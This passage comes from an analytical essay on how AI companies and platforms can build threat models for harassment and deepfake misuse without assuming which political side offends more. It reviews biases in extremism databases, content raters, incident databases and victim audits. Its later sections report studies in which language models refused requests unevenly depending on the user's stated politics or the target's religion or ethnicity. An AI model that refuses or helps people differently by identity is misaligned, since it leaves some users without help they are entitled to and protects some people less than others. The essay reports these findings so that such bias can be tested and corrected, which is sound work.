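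People were complaining about the SPLC's figures long before the criminal case. Allison, who considers the far right the greater threat, calls the SPLC an infamous example of skewed data because it inflated the number of hate groups. The SPLC's map counts groups rather than attacks, so an inflated map adds no incidents to CSIS's total. But Ungar-Sargon reports that CSIS's methodology lists the SPLC and the ADL among its sources. Both organizations watch the far right closely, so a team that takes leads from them will probably hear of more right-wing incidents than left-wing ones, even if every incident is real.

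CSIS could test how much this matters by recounting without the incidents it knows of only through the SPLC or the ADL. Allison's recheck gives some reason to expect a small effect, because the incidents that CSIS had missed were mostly right-wing. The test would be worth doing regardless of the outcome in court, since a verdict wouldn't show whether a particular attack took place or whether the coding was sound.

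Changes in policing could affect future counts more than any of these disputes. START warns that PIRUS probably overrepresents Islamists in the years after 2001 because reporters were looking for them. According to the Washington Institute (2026), the White House's May 2026 counterterrorism strategy lists Islamists, violent left-wing extremists, and drug cartels and gangs as the main types of terrorist threat. If investigators follow that list, they will uncover more left-wing plots and fewer right-wing ones, and the databases will show a shift to the left even if the number of plotters on each side stays the same.

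## Whether other records can stand in for data on harassers

Even if the extremism databases agreed on every case, they would describe shootings, bombings and arsons, not harassment. Using them to rank political groups as likely harassers means assuming that attackers and harassers come from the same groups in similar proportions. Other people make similar assumptions when they use suspended accounts, posts labelled as toxic, news stories about AI, or lists of victims. All of these records are easier to obtain than a survey that asks people about both their politics and their conduct.

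### From attacks to harassment

American databases counted between 40 and 332 terrorist incidents in 2025, depending on their rules for inclusion. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 2.6% of American adults said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake since turning 18, which would be about 7 million people. If each of the 332 incidents had one attacker, and every attacker was among those 7 million people, about one in 20,000 of them would be an attacker.

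A researcher would have to assume that the databases rank violent groups correctly to learn about the 7 million from the few hundred. That is roughly true of deaths over ten years but doubtful for incidents in a single year. The researcher would also have to assume that the ordinary supporters of two causes differ in the same way as their extremists do, but a movement could have a very violent fringe and otherwise gentle members. Jasko and colleagues couldn't test this second assumption because everyone in their American sample was already an extremist.

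A gap between groups is unlikely to stay the same size when the act is more common, but people who make this leap also assume that it does. If hostility follows a bell curve in two groups, and only people above a very high threshold attack anyone, the second group's average hostility needs to be only about 0.3 standard deviations higher for it to commit four times as many attacks per person. The table shows what that difference in hostility would mean for harassment if 3% of the first group harass someone.

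| | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political attacks | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 4 |
| Harassment, if the same hostility causes both | 3% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| Harassment, if the two tendencies correlate at 0.3 | 3% | 3.6% | 1.2 |

A fourfold gap in violence becomes a less than twofold gap in harassment, and almost no gap if the tendency to harass is only loosely related to the tendency to attack. Nobody has measured the correlation between the two tendencies, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out everything else that affects harassment. If the first group had more young men, or used image generators more, it could include more harassers than the second despite committing a quarter as many attacks.

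The last assumption, that harassers have political motives, is false for most sexual deepfakes, since offenders most often target current or former partners and often describe what they did as an experiment or a joke. It is more plausible for hateful images of refugees, and for extremists who already threaten people. A man who stalks a mayor over her pride flag policies might well use a generator to humiliate her. His threats give a company that finds his account good reason to examine it, whether or not his motive is political.

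### Who decides what counts as abuse

Platforms act against far more people than the police do, so their records avoid the problem of tiny samples. One study of platform data, *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), compares left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts for toxicity, a general term for abusive, hateful or violent language. Harassment was the most common kind, and toxic posts were more common on the right for most campaign issues. But the study counts posts rather than people, and someone first has to decide which posts are toxic.

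In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested how much that decision depends on who makes it. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less racist (r = −0.44) and were more likely to find African American English offensive. A platform with mostly conservative raters would therefore probably record less racism and more abuse by Black users than one with mostly liberal raters.

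Some of this disagreement is about politics rather than perception. One of the five hostile posts reads "Where is white history month?", which many conservatives would call a complaint about double standards. Raters' scores for racist beliefs correlated even more strongly with their ratings (r = −0.57), but that questionnaire includes items about whether racial inequality exists, so the objection to the older racism scales applies to it too.

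In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Raters with more racist beliefs still rated posts as less racist, but the researchers did not report political leaning as a significant predictor for these posts.

Newer research doesn't show a consistent direction. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had people label 1,000 posts from X about the 2024 American election. Raters further to the right were slightly more likely to call a post hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14), the opposite of what Sap and colleagues found for posts hostile to Black people. The definition of hate speech was broad enough to include false statements that damage someone's reputation, and many election posts attack politicians. The study had only 34 raters, six of them conservative and three Republican, so one or two unusual raters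 could have produced the result.

Even attitudes associated with the right can predict opposite judgments about whether a post is sexist. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 people in Britain who relabelled posts from two collections of sexist and ordinary text. People high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) were more likely to call a post sexist, perhaps because they hold chivalrous views of women, while people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) were less likely to. The RWA result is uncertain because the raters with the highest scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate ones.

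The same study shows how much the count of abusive posts can depend on the raters. Under the original labels, 346 of 1,600 posts were abusive. A majority of Jiang and colleagues' own raters judged 503 of the same 1,600 posts abusive, 45% more.

Automated moderation can repeat these differences. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes models trained separately on Republicans', Democrats' and independents' ratings of comments on LGBTQ+ news. The models agreed with each other more than the people had, but each still reflected its raters' politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues told language models to judge posts as an imaginary person with strong left-wing or right-wing views. On a task about political targets, the models tended to defend that person's side. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed this.

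Republicans and Democrats still agree to some extent about which posts to remove. *Illusory interparty disagreement* describes an experiment in which Americans decided whether to remove hateful posts. Both groups prioritized removing posts against Black and Jewish people over posts against white people. Overall, participants removed 60.4% of the posts against Black people and 54.6% of those against white people. Raters' politics probably matters least for open hatred and most for borderline posts, and there may be enough borderline posts to determine which side looks worse.

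User complaints are also filtered by what users object to. In a survey of 3,057 Americans reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Democrats were more likely to say they would mute, block or unfollow people for content that was false, nasty or racist, while Republicans were more likely to do so for "woke" content. If people report posts for similar reasons, a platform's rules will match one side's complaints better than the other's. Complaint totals can also count the same post many times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure against harm from AI, warns of this problem in the figures platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act.

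### Unequal punishment under a neutral rule

Suppose a platform suspends 100 of every 1,000 users on one political side and 25 of every 1,000 on the other. The table shows how this could happen either because the platform is biased or because the first side behaves worse.

| | Rule-breakers per 1,000 users | Share of them suspended | Users suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral platform, first side | 200 | 50% | 100 |
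| Neutral platform, second side | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Biased platform, first side | 125 | 80% | 100 |
| Biased platform, second side | 125 | 20% | 25 |

Suspensions alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the platform's own decisions.

Mosleh and colleagues studied misinformation and account suspensions on Twitter in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half with one supporting Joe Biden. The researchers recorded which news sites each user linked to in the month before the election, and checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group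 and 4.5% of the Biden group.

Mosleh and colleagues then needed to identify unreliable news sites without building political bias into the ratings. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites. Because fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, so a neutral rule against misinformation would have led to more suspensions among Trump supporters. The same pattern of sharing appeared in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

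The study is good evidence that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, but Twitter could still have been harsher on one side even if the two sides behaved differently. David Rand, one of the researchers, also warned that the users studied didn't represent Americans in general and that the study covered a particular period.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses a different check on raters' bias. On X, users can propose a "Community Note" saying that a post is misleading, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans' posts received 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the 19,569 notes that passed this test. If Democrats had simply been targeting their opponents, the requirement for agreement should have reduced the gap.

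Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans were simply posting more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans. Chen and colleagues found that most of the biggest spreaders of AI election images leaned right, but they lacked such a comparison.

But both studies concern misinformation, and neither measured how often the people who share it also harass others. Someone can share false stories about an election without insulting anyone, and someone who "undresses" a colleague's photograph may never post about politics. Researchers could adapt the method by having politically balanced groups of raters judge a random sample of AI-made images without seeing who posted them, then comparing the results with each side's suspensions. This would still miss any images that people didn't post publicly.

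### What reaches an AI incident database

Some databases specifically record incidents involving AI. The public AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news reports, and the OECD's monitor also relies heavily on news coverage. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, from researchers at Purdue University, covers deepfakes with political content. A 2024 taxonomy from Google DeepMind researchers classifies about 200 reported cases of misuse by method, such as impersonation, and by goal, such as making money or influencing opinion.

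*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters a case must pass to enter such a collection. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and report it in a source the database draws on, and the case must fit the database's definition. Biases at each step multiply. If offenders target two kinds of victim equally, but one kind is twice as likely to discover a fake and twice as likely to interest a journalist, the database will contain four times as many cases with that kind of victim.

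According to the same framework, the cases most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and new, and happen to English speakers who have resources and speak out. A deepfake of a famous singer is very likely to be recorded, but a fake that a man shows to three friends has almost no chance, because the victim may never know about it.

The AI Incident Database depends almost entirely on English-language reports, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of the incidents that reach the press, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). News editors also prefer surprising or controversial stories. A politically motivated fake is probably more newsworthy than a fake of someone's former girlfriend, so incident databases probably exaggerate the share of harassment that is political. Public interest also changes, so a rise in recorded incidents may only reflect more press coverage of AI.

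The definition of an incident can fit harassment poorly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harm that builds up over time. James Florence's harassment campaigns lasted 16 years. Coders might count them as one incident or as dozens, and the campaigns might not have been recorded at all if he had not been prosecuted.

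Duplication causes the opposite error. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three collections, including the OECD's. According to the paper, one product can generate many incidents, and different collections may record related events separately. Every case came through a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform, and none included a child's own account.

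The databases contain even less information about offenders. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the "deployer", meaning whoever put the AI system into use, was unknown in only 4% of cases in the AI Incident Database. But the most frequent deployer was the carmaker Tesla, and identifying a deployer is different from identifying who typed an abusive request. The study of child-related incidents did not code the deployer or anyone's role in the event.

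There seems to be no reliable figure for how often these databases identify the person behind a case of harassment, or record that person's politics. Cases with a named offender also tend to be ones that ended in an arrest, so they share the bias of court records towards people who were persistent or easy to trace. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. An abuser who uses ChatGPT is therefore probably more likely to appear in them than one who uses an obscure app from an anonymous developer.

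The people who submit and review cases can introduce political slant. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits partly for this reason, though it infers the risk from the manual process and doesn't measure it. An audit could check whether coders treat equally cruel fakes of left-wing and right-wing politicians the same way.

### Lists of victims

When the offender is unknown, researchers can try to work backwards from the victim. The best test of this idea is an audit of European politicians, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. He found 138 women and nine men. After he adjusted for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, women's odds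 of appearing were about 33 times men's.

Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven produced results, and those happened to belong to real adult performers, which suggests that the sites weren't generating pages for every possible name.

*Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the audit found actual fake images or videos for 38 of the 147 politicians. For the others, it found traces of deleted material or pages that invited visitors to make a fake. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search results whose content could no longer be found.

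The audit is strong evidence about who is targeted on these sites, but it contains no information about who made the material. Women were 94% of the politicians found, but it would be an obvious mistake to infer that women make 94% of the fakes. People make the same mistake when they treat the victim's party as a clue to the offender's.

Suppose two parties have 100 members each, with 50 women in the left-wing party and 20 in the right-wing one. If offenders who know nothing about politics target one woman in ten and no men, there will be five victims on the left and two on the right. The difference comes entirely from the number of women in each party, though a newspaper might blame right-wing harassers for it. Shultz's adjustments help separate victims' sex from their politics, but no adjustment can supply the missing information about offenders.

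For *Targeted and Ignored*, a follow-up audit of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites in September 2026 for all 720 members and found 50, of whom 46 were women. The victims came from across the political spectrum, including The Left, the centre-right EPP and the far-right ESN. That spread would result if each side harassed the other, but also if one side harassed women in every party, or if most offenders didn't care about party.

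Some pages may not be the work of someone who dislikes the victim. For 22 of the 50, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudify" app. The owner of such a site may just want visitors to pay for the app. Shultz and colleagues also note that some sites may use a politician's name only to attract searches, without ever having hosted a fake, and that offenders are often difficult to identify.

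The choice of sample matters too. In an earlier EDMO post with the same main title, Shultz reported preliminary results for about 2,200 politicians in eight democracies. Those in countries with laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear, and he suggested that bans have a mild deterrent effect. In the larger audit, politicians in countries with such laws were no less exposed, so the evidence for deterrence is now weaker.

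One famous victim can also change which party appears to be targeted more. Tampa Free Press' *The Digital Double* describes a count of 156 deepfakes of American officials, 119 of them of Republicans. Ninety were of Donald Trump, and Democrats made up 56% of the other 66. Neither figure shows who made the fakes, and a fake of Trump could come from an opponent mocking him or a supporter glorifying him.

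Even a list of hostile acts can mix very different offenders. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* identifies 58 incidents in which people used AI to obstruct or intimidate European journalists between 2022 and 2026. The incidents came from a database to which journalists report attacks themselves, so an attack could be included without press coverage. But 17 of the 58 were scams that exploited a journalist's reputation, and a scammer who fakes an investment tip from a financial reporter probably has no grievance against the reporter.

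### What AI companies see

Of the record-keepers considered here, only AI companies can see harassment being prepared. OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 and 2026 include harassers who don't fit on a domestic political scale, such as the apparently Chinese users who targeted the activist Mahrang Baloch and the politician Sanae Takaichi. We would learn nothing useful about American or European voters by calling these users left-wing because China has a communist government, or right-wing because they were defending an authoritarian state. A threat model with categories only for the domestic left and right would leave them out.

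But companies choose which cases to publish. An investigation is more likely to make a good report if it is finished, unusual and safe to discuss. A company may also find it easier to expose a foreign government than to accuse supporters of a party in its own country. So a report that mentions no domestic partisans is weak evidence that they aren't harassing anyone, and a report full of them wouldn't show that they were typical of harassers.

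The missing denominators are an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a company's investigators examine 1,000 suspicious accounts linked to one political movement and 100 linked to another, and find harassment in 10% of each group. The company could truthfully report banning 100 accounts from the first movement and ten from the second. Readers would see a tenfold difference, even though the investigators found the same rate in both groups. To interpret the bans, readers would need to know how many accounts the company examined, why it chose them, and how many users each movement had.

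Trends have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each company invests in detection. If a company doubles its team of investigators, it may report more abuse even if its users' behavior hasn't changed. The disclosures also mix harm that may have occurred with harm that the company prevented, for example by banning an account before the user had harmed anyone. A rise in banned accounts could therefore reflect worsening abuse or better safeguards.

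Companies could publish how many accounts they reviewed, why they reviewed each one and what they found when they checked accounts at random. Outsiders could then estimate how common harassment is on a service, though the random sample would have to be large to include many cases of something so rare, and checking it would raise privacy concerns. These figures still wouldn't show most users' politics, since people have no reason to mention how they vote when they ask for a fake nude of a classmate.

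## How to build a misuse threat model without a political prior

A company writing a threat model has to describe the people it wants to stop, but it doesn't need to know how its users vote. Regulators and AI companies mostly describe these people by their conduct, and leave whoever applies the rules to decide who is likely to offend.

### How official guidance describes offenders

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out voluntary practices for developers whose models could endanger public safety or national security. It therefore starts from what people could do with a model. Abbate and Lekas, commenting for a software trade body, noted that the first draft listed the difficulty of profiling malicious actors among the main challenges. NIST published the second draft in January 2025, and Werner still described the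 guidance as a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024).

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the communications regulator, Ofcom, to assess the risks of illegal content online, and social platforms to then assess their own risks. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) lists 13 specific risk factors for harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. All 13 are types or features of a service, such as fake profiles, direct messages and image posting. A general factor covers user demographics, but it mainly concerns who suffers harm.

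However, Ofcom also tells platforms to consider "groups at risk, and groups increasing risk" among their users. The risk factors don't establish which groups increase the risk of harassment, so a company has to decide for itself and could easily rely on a political prior.

Ofcom's *Register of Risks* (2024, updated June 2026) contains the evidence behind these factors. The 2024 edition describes perpetrators as "a very broad range of people and organisations", from state agencies to individuals acting alone. For intimate image abuse, it classifies offenders by sex and by their relationship to the victim. The chapter on hate mostly describes the targets. Political types do appear in some places. For example, Ofcom associates livestreaming with far-right lone attackers.

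OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also define forbidden uses mainly by conduct. Their usage policies ban harassment and non-consensual sexual images no matter who the user is. The companies do exclude some groups of people, mostly through minimum ages and lists of supported countries.

### How a political prior gets in

A company can write a neutral rule about conduct and still choose one-sided evidence. For example, the Register reports 1,605 online hate crimes in England and Wales in 2017–18, flagged by race, religion, sexual orientation, disability or transgender identity. Parliament and the police have good reasons to give certain groups special protection, but a company can't use this total to compare offenders on the left and right, because it leaves out attacks on people for their politics.

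The Register also draws on charities that record abuse of Muslims, Jews and LGBT people. These charities are an obvious source for those groups, but they don't aim to collect comparable figures on abuse of police officers or evangelical Christians.

Test prompts can be one-sided too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often older models such as GPT-4o refused requests aimed at different groups. Among religious groups, every model refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims. Christians and atheists were repeatedly among the three groups with the lowest refusal rates. A company that tested such a model only with attacks on Muslims would overestimate its safeguards.

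Uneven refusals also distort a company's own records. Suppose users make 1,000 abusive requests about Muslims and 1,000 about Christians, and the generator refuses 900 of the requests about Muslims and 600 of those about Christians. The refusal log will contain 1.5 times as many requests about Muslims as about Christians, while the finished images will include four times as many attacks on Christians as on Muslims. Both differences come from the safeguard, so anyone who guessed the offenders' politics from either record would be misled.

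Labels can have a similar effect, partly because raters' politics influence what they call abusive and partly because the words carry political associations. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten language models matched pairs of policy questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. If a company uses a language model to sort its incident reports, the totals may therefore depend on whose terms the company uses to name the categories.

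### When a model guesses who is asking

A generator can also treat people differently based on information about them in the conversation. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model. They began each conversation with a short biography describing the user as, for example, a conservative, a woman or a fan of a particular American football team, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. They sent more than 225,000 requests and used GPT-4o to judge which replies were refusals.

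GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests for political arguments that didn't match the user's stated politics:

| Request | Refusals to conservative users | Refusals to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

If both kinds of request were equally common, the model would refuse conservatives 56% of the time and liberals 58%, so neither side would get much less help overall. The model also seemed to infer politics from other details. The more Republican a football team's fans were, the more closely the model's refusals to them resembled its refusals to conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

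Requests for information that OpenAI's rules restricted were the most similar to requests for abuse. Stated politics made no significant difference to how often the model refused them (p = 0.18). The model refused women, younger people and Asian Americans more often, but this result is less certain than it looks. ChatGPT had written five biographies for each identity, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, refusal rates for these requests differed significantly. Part of the gap between men and women could therefore come from the particular biographies used.

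Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested newer models by giving each one a user's biography and then a question from a national election survey, to be answered on a five-point scale. They varied the user's politics, race, sex, age and education but kept the question the same. The table shows how often three of the models declined to answer at the first attempt.

| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Politically neutral user |
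|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (older) | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and the two Llama models all refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how they treated neutral users. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused users who stated any politics more often than neutral users, while the Llama models refused liberals less often than neutral users. Most of the other models hardly ever refused, and GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time, with no gap of five points or more between any of the groups.

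These were opinion questions, many of them about abortion or Gaza. A model that is less likely to give a conservative an opinion on abortion might still treat everyone alike when asked for a fake nude image of a colleague. The results are a good reason for a company to test its own generator with abusive requests, some with a stated political identity and some without. The test matters more if the product remembers earlier conversations, because the user may have mentioned politics weeks before.

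A threat model for an image editor also needs to consider who is in the picture, because models can refuse more often for some groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on describing people in photographs. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four rarely refused anyone. Describing someone is harmless compared with undressing them, but an editor with refusals this uneven would protect some people better than others.

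Companies that use language models to simulate users also risk losing most of a demographic group before a test begins. For *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer a survey about abortion as 627 different personas. The model failed to give a valid answer at least once for 75.0% of the personas whose race was listed as "Other", compared with 8.1% of the White personas.

### Define the act and list the actors

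Suppose a social platform plans to add an image editor like Grok's on X, where a user can reply to someone's photograph and ask for changes. The editor would carry legal risk, since, according to the lawyer Terry Green, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in early 2026. Ofcom's checklist of risk factors doesn't list built-in image generators, but a platform must carry out a new assessment before making any significant change to its design.

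The team should first define the act without mentioning who does it. One possible definition is "using the editor to make a sexualised or degrading picture of an identifiable real person who has not agreed to it". The team should count sexualised and degrading pictures separately, because people of different politics will probably agree on whether a woman's clothes have been removed, but not on whether a cartoon of a president is degrading. It should also keep a third count for hateful pictures of whole groups. If the team's only example of these is a picture that demeans migrants, its definition is already politically biased.

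The team also has to decide whether it is counting users, requests, finished pictures or posts.

The next step is to list possible offenders by motive, access and relationship to the target. The table is a starting point for the imagined platform, and its order doesn't indicate how common each type is.

| Possible offender | Motive | Access | Relationship to the target | Safeguard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
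| Former partner | Revenge or control | Private and public photographs | Intimate | Refuse sexual edits of real people; handle complaints within hours |
| Classmate or colleague | A joke or showing off | Public posts, shared friends | Acquaintance | Let people block edits of their photographs |
| Habitual user | Sexual interest or recognition | Strangers' public photographs | Usually none | Withdraw the editor after a confirmed case |
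| Partisan of any side | Humiliating an opponent | News photographs | Public figure or member of a disliked group | Test with targets from across politics |
| Blackmailer | Money | Profile pictures, several accounts | Stranger | Look for linked accounts and demands for payment |
| State-linked network | Discrediting a critic | Several accounts, other companies' tools | Activist or foreign politician | Investigate the network |

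The table lists politics as a motive, which a request or a caption may reveal, and not as a description of the user. Someone who fakes a nude picture of a former girlfriend belongs in the first row, whether they are liberal or conservative.

Ofcom cites figures that show why the abuser's relationship to the victim is useful in a threat model. Among people who contacted Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline in 2023 and whose abuser was known, 67% named a current or former partner. The abusers were men in 82% of women's cases and criminal gangs in 90% of men's cases. A faster complaints process would therefore help many of the women, and better detection of blackmail would help many of the men. The true share of partners is probably lower than 67%, because victims can identify a former husband more easily than a stranger.

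### State each group claim with its numbers

Any claim about a group in the threat model should state what percentage of the group's members who could have committed the misuse did so, with an uncertainty interval, and compare it with the percentage for everyone else. It should also include the source, place and dates.

The far right uses image generators to degrade people, but nobody can say whether it does so more than other groups, because the evidence comes mainly from collections of far-right posts.

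In the Spanish survey of people aged 16 to 29 in mid-2024, about 16% of those on the right said they had shared a sexual fake of someone close to them (95% confidence interval 12% to 20%), compared with about 10% (8% to 12%) of everyone else who gave a political position. This result covers only young Spaniards and only sharing. The survey found no clear difference between the two groups in making fakes. An editing tool that posts its results in a public thread combines making with sharing, so it isn't obvious which finding applies to it.

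The records from X support a claim with no political content. Of 19,998 users who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) had a confirmed case of abuse. The confidence interval is narrow (3.9% to 4.5%), but it accounts only for sampling error, not for abuse the researchers couldn't see or mistakes in the coding, which could easily matter more.

### Swap the labels, then count again

The team can now swap the political labels in each claim and check whether it would still make the same decision. Suppose a draft tells reviewers to check right-wing accounts first because people on the right in the Spanish survey were more likely to have shared fakes. The swapped draft has the same numbers but tells reviewers to check left-wing accounts first. Someone who accepts one draft but calls the evidence in the other weak is relying on something besides the survey.

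Swapping the groups in a claim tests whether the team would make the same decision about either group given the same evidence. The team can still recognize that the evidence is stronger for one group. If five good studies pointed to one group and none to the other, a fair reader would accept only the claim about the first group.

The team could also use swaps in its test prompts, asking the editor for the same humiliating edit of left-wing and right-wing politicians, activists and clergy, matched by sex, age and fame. It should vary the user's stated politics separately, because a model might respond to the target, the user or the combination. Small tests will miss many differences in compliance. The team would need about 430 requests against each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 5% compliance for one side and 10% for the other.

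The team should decide in advance what counts as a refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted a reply that only asked for clarification as a refusal, since the user still didn't get what they had asked for. But when a request is abusive, a clarifying question may only delay the abuse, so the team should also record what happens after the user answers it.

Swapping one target for another can be unfair when they are different kinds of target, such as a religious minority and a police force, and the law may protect one more than the other. It's better to compare one religion with another, or one party's politicians with another's. It's also better to keep the target's legal category separate from the company's own judgement of what is cruel.

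Next, raters of mixed politics should code a sample of pictures without seeing who made them. In the study of Grok on X, a single researcher made the final decision on every case. A platform could have six people rate each of 300 of its own cases, with two raters from the left, two from the right and two from neither. If they agree on which pictures are sexualised but not on which are degrading, the team can rely on the count of sexualised pictures and report the count of degrading ones as a range. The team shouldn't base any decision on a group difference that appears only under one side's coding.

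After that, the team needs a second dataset, preferably from a platform with different users. In the Canadian election data, the gap between right and left found on X almost vanished on Bluesky. A team looking only at X might have mistaken a pattern on one platform for a general fact about the right. There seems to be no second survey to check the Spanish result against, so the threat model should list it as "untested".

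### Drop claims that change no safeguard

A claim about users' politics may be true and still not help a platform prevent misuse. Suppose the Spanish difference is real and also holds for the new editor. The platform would still refuse to undress people no matter who asked, let users protect their own photographs, and remove fakes quickly. The claim would add only one step, checking right-wing accounts first, and the Spanish figures showed that most of the people checked would be innocent. The threat model can therefore leave the claim out.

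The figures on repeat users are much more useful. The 839 users on X were responsible for 1,526 confirmed cases, so 687 cases, or 45%, came after a user's first. If X had detected every first case at once and withdrawn the editor from that user, it could have prevented at most those 687. The real benefit would be smaller, because detection takes time and people open new accounts. Even so, withdrawing the editor after a first confirmed case could address a large share of the abuse without considering users' politics.

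Other safeguards also work without guessing anything about the user. According to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*, Ofcom wants certain platforms to use hash matching, which turns a known image into a digital identifier so that software can spot further uploads. Hash matching can catch copies of a fake that someone has already reported but not a new fake, so the platform also needs to restrict the image editor.

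Companies often skip this last step. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) examined 104 records from the first year of the British rules and found notable problems. The law firm Katten reports that most of the records identified the expected risk factors, but few companies used them thoroughly to work out how their own design choices increased the danger. If a threat model lists "anonymous accounts" or "young men", readers should be able to find the safeguard that depends on that entry.

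### The cost of ignoring real differences

Critics can reasonably object that this procedure ignores useful information. Safety teams are small, and if one group really does offend more, checking everyone equally means spending hours on people who are less likely to offend. Victims bear the consequences. After a terrorist attack or during a riot, a platform that refuses to consider which movement is stirring up hatred may leave a minority unprotected while it waits for a second dataset.

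Conduct is usually a much better guide than politics, which weakens the argument about wasted effort. Suppose half of the editor's users belong to a group that is twice as likely to abuse it, and the overall rate is 4.2%, as on X. Checking 1,000 people at random would find about 42 offenders, while checking 1,000 from the higher-risk group would find about 56. But of the 839 users on X with at least one confirmed case, 170, or 20%, had another in the five weeks the researchers covered. Group membership would be as good a guide only if members offended at almost five times the overall rate.

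A platform learns of past conduct only after someone has been hurt. To prevent first offences, a default refusal to undress anyone works better in practice than the checks a group profile could prompt, because it applies to every first offender and doesn't require reviewers to find them among thousands of innocent people.

The objection about exposed minorities is stronger, but protecting them depends mostly on knowing who is targeted and when. Ofcom cites 1,109 online anti-Muslim cases recorded by the monitoring group Tell MAMA after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, a 335% increase on the same period a year earlier. The Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, recorded 630 online antisemitic incidents in the first half of 2024, up 153%. A platform could use those figures to add reviewers and tighten the editor's restrictions on attacks against both groups after similar events, whoever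 the attackers were. Ofcom already works partly in this way. Its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) covers its letters to platforms about likely abuse of World Cup players and pundits, and about unrest in Belfast.

Even so, if a political group really is more dangerous in a way that conduct, targets and timing don't reveal, the platform will miss some abuse it could have found. It should therefore keep a claim about a group if the difference is large, holds up in a second dataset and leads to a better safeguard. In an emergency, it could also act on weaker evidence for a few days, provided someone has to justify any extension.

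### When information about groups helps

Group averages are most useful when a company is deciding where to offer help. Ofcom cites a survey in which 20% of people aged 16 to 19 had experienced some form of deepfake abuse, compared with 3.4% of those aged 50 to 64. That is a good reason to send speakers to schools before groups for older adults. If a particular school has no problem, the talk will have taken an hour of the pupils' time without accusing anyone. The speaker should address the whole class, even though boys are more likely to offend, because girls also need to know how to get a picture removed, and any pupil may be asked to share one.

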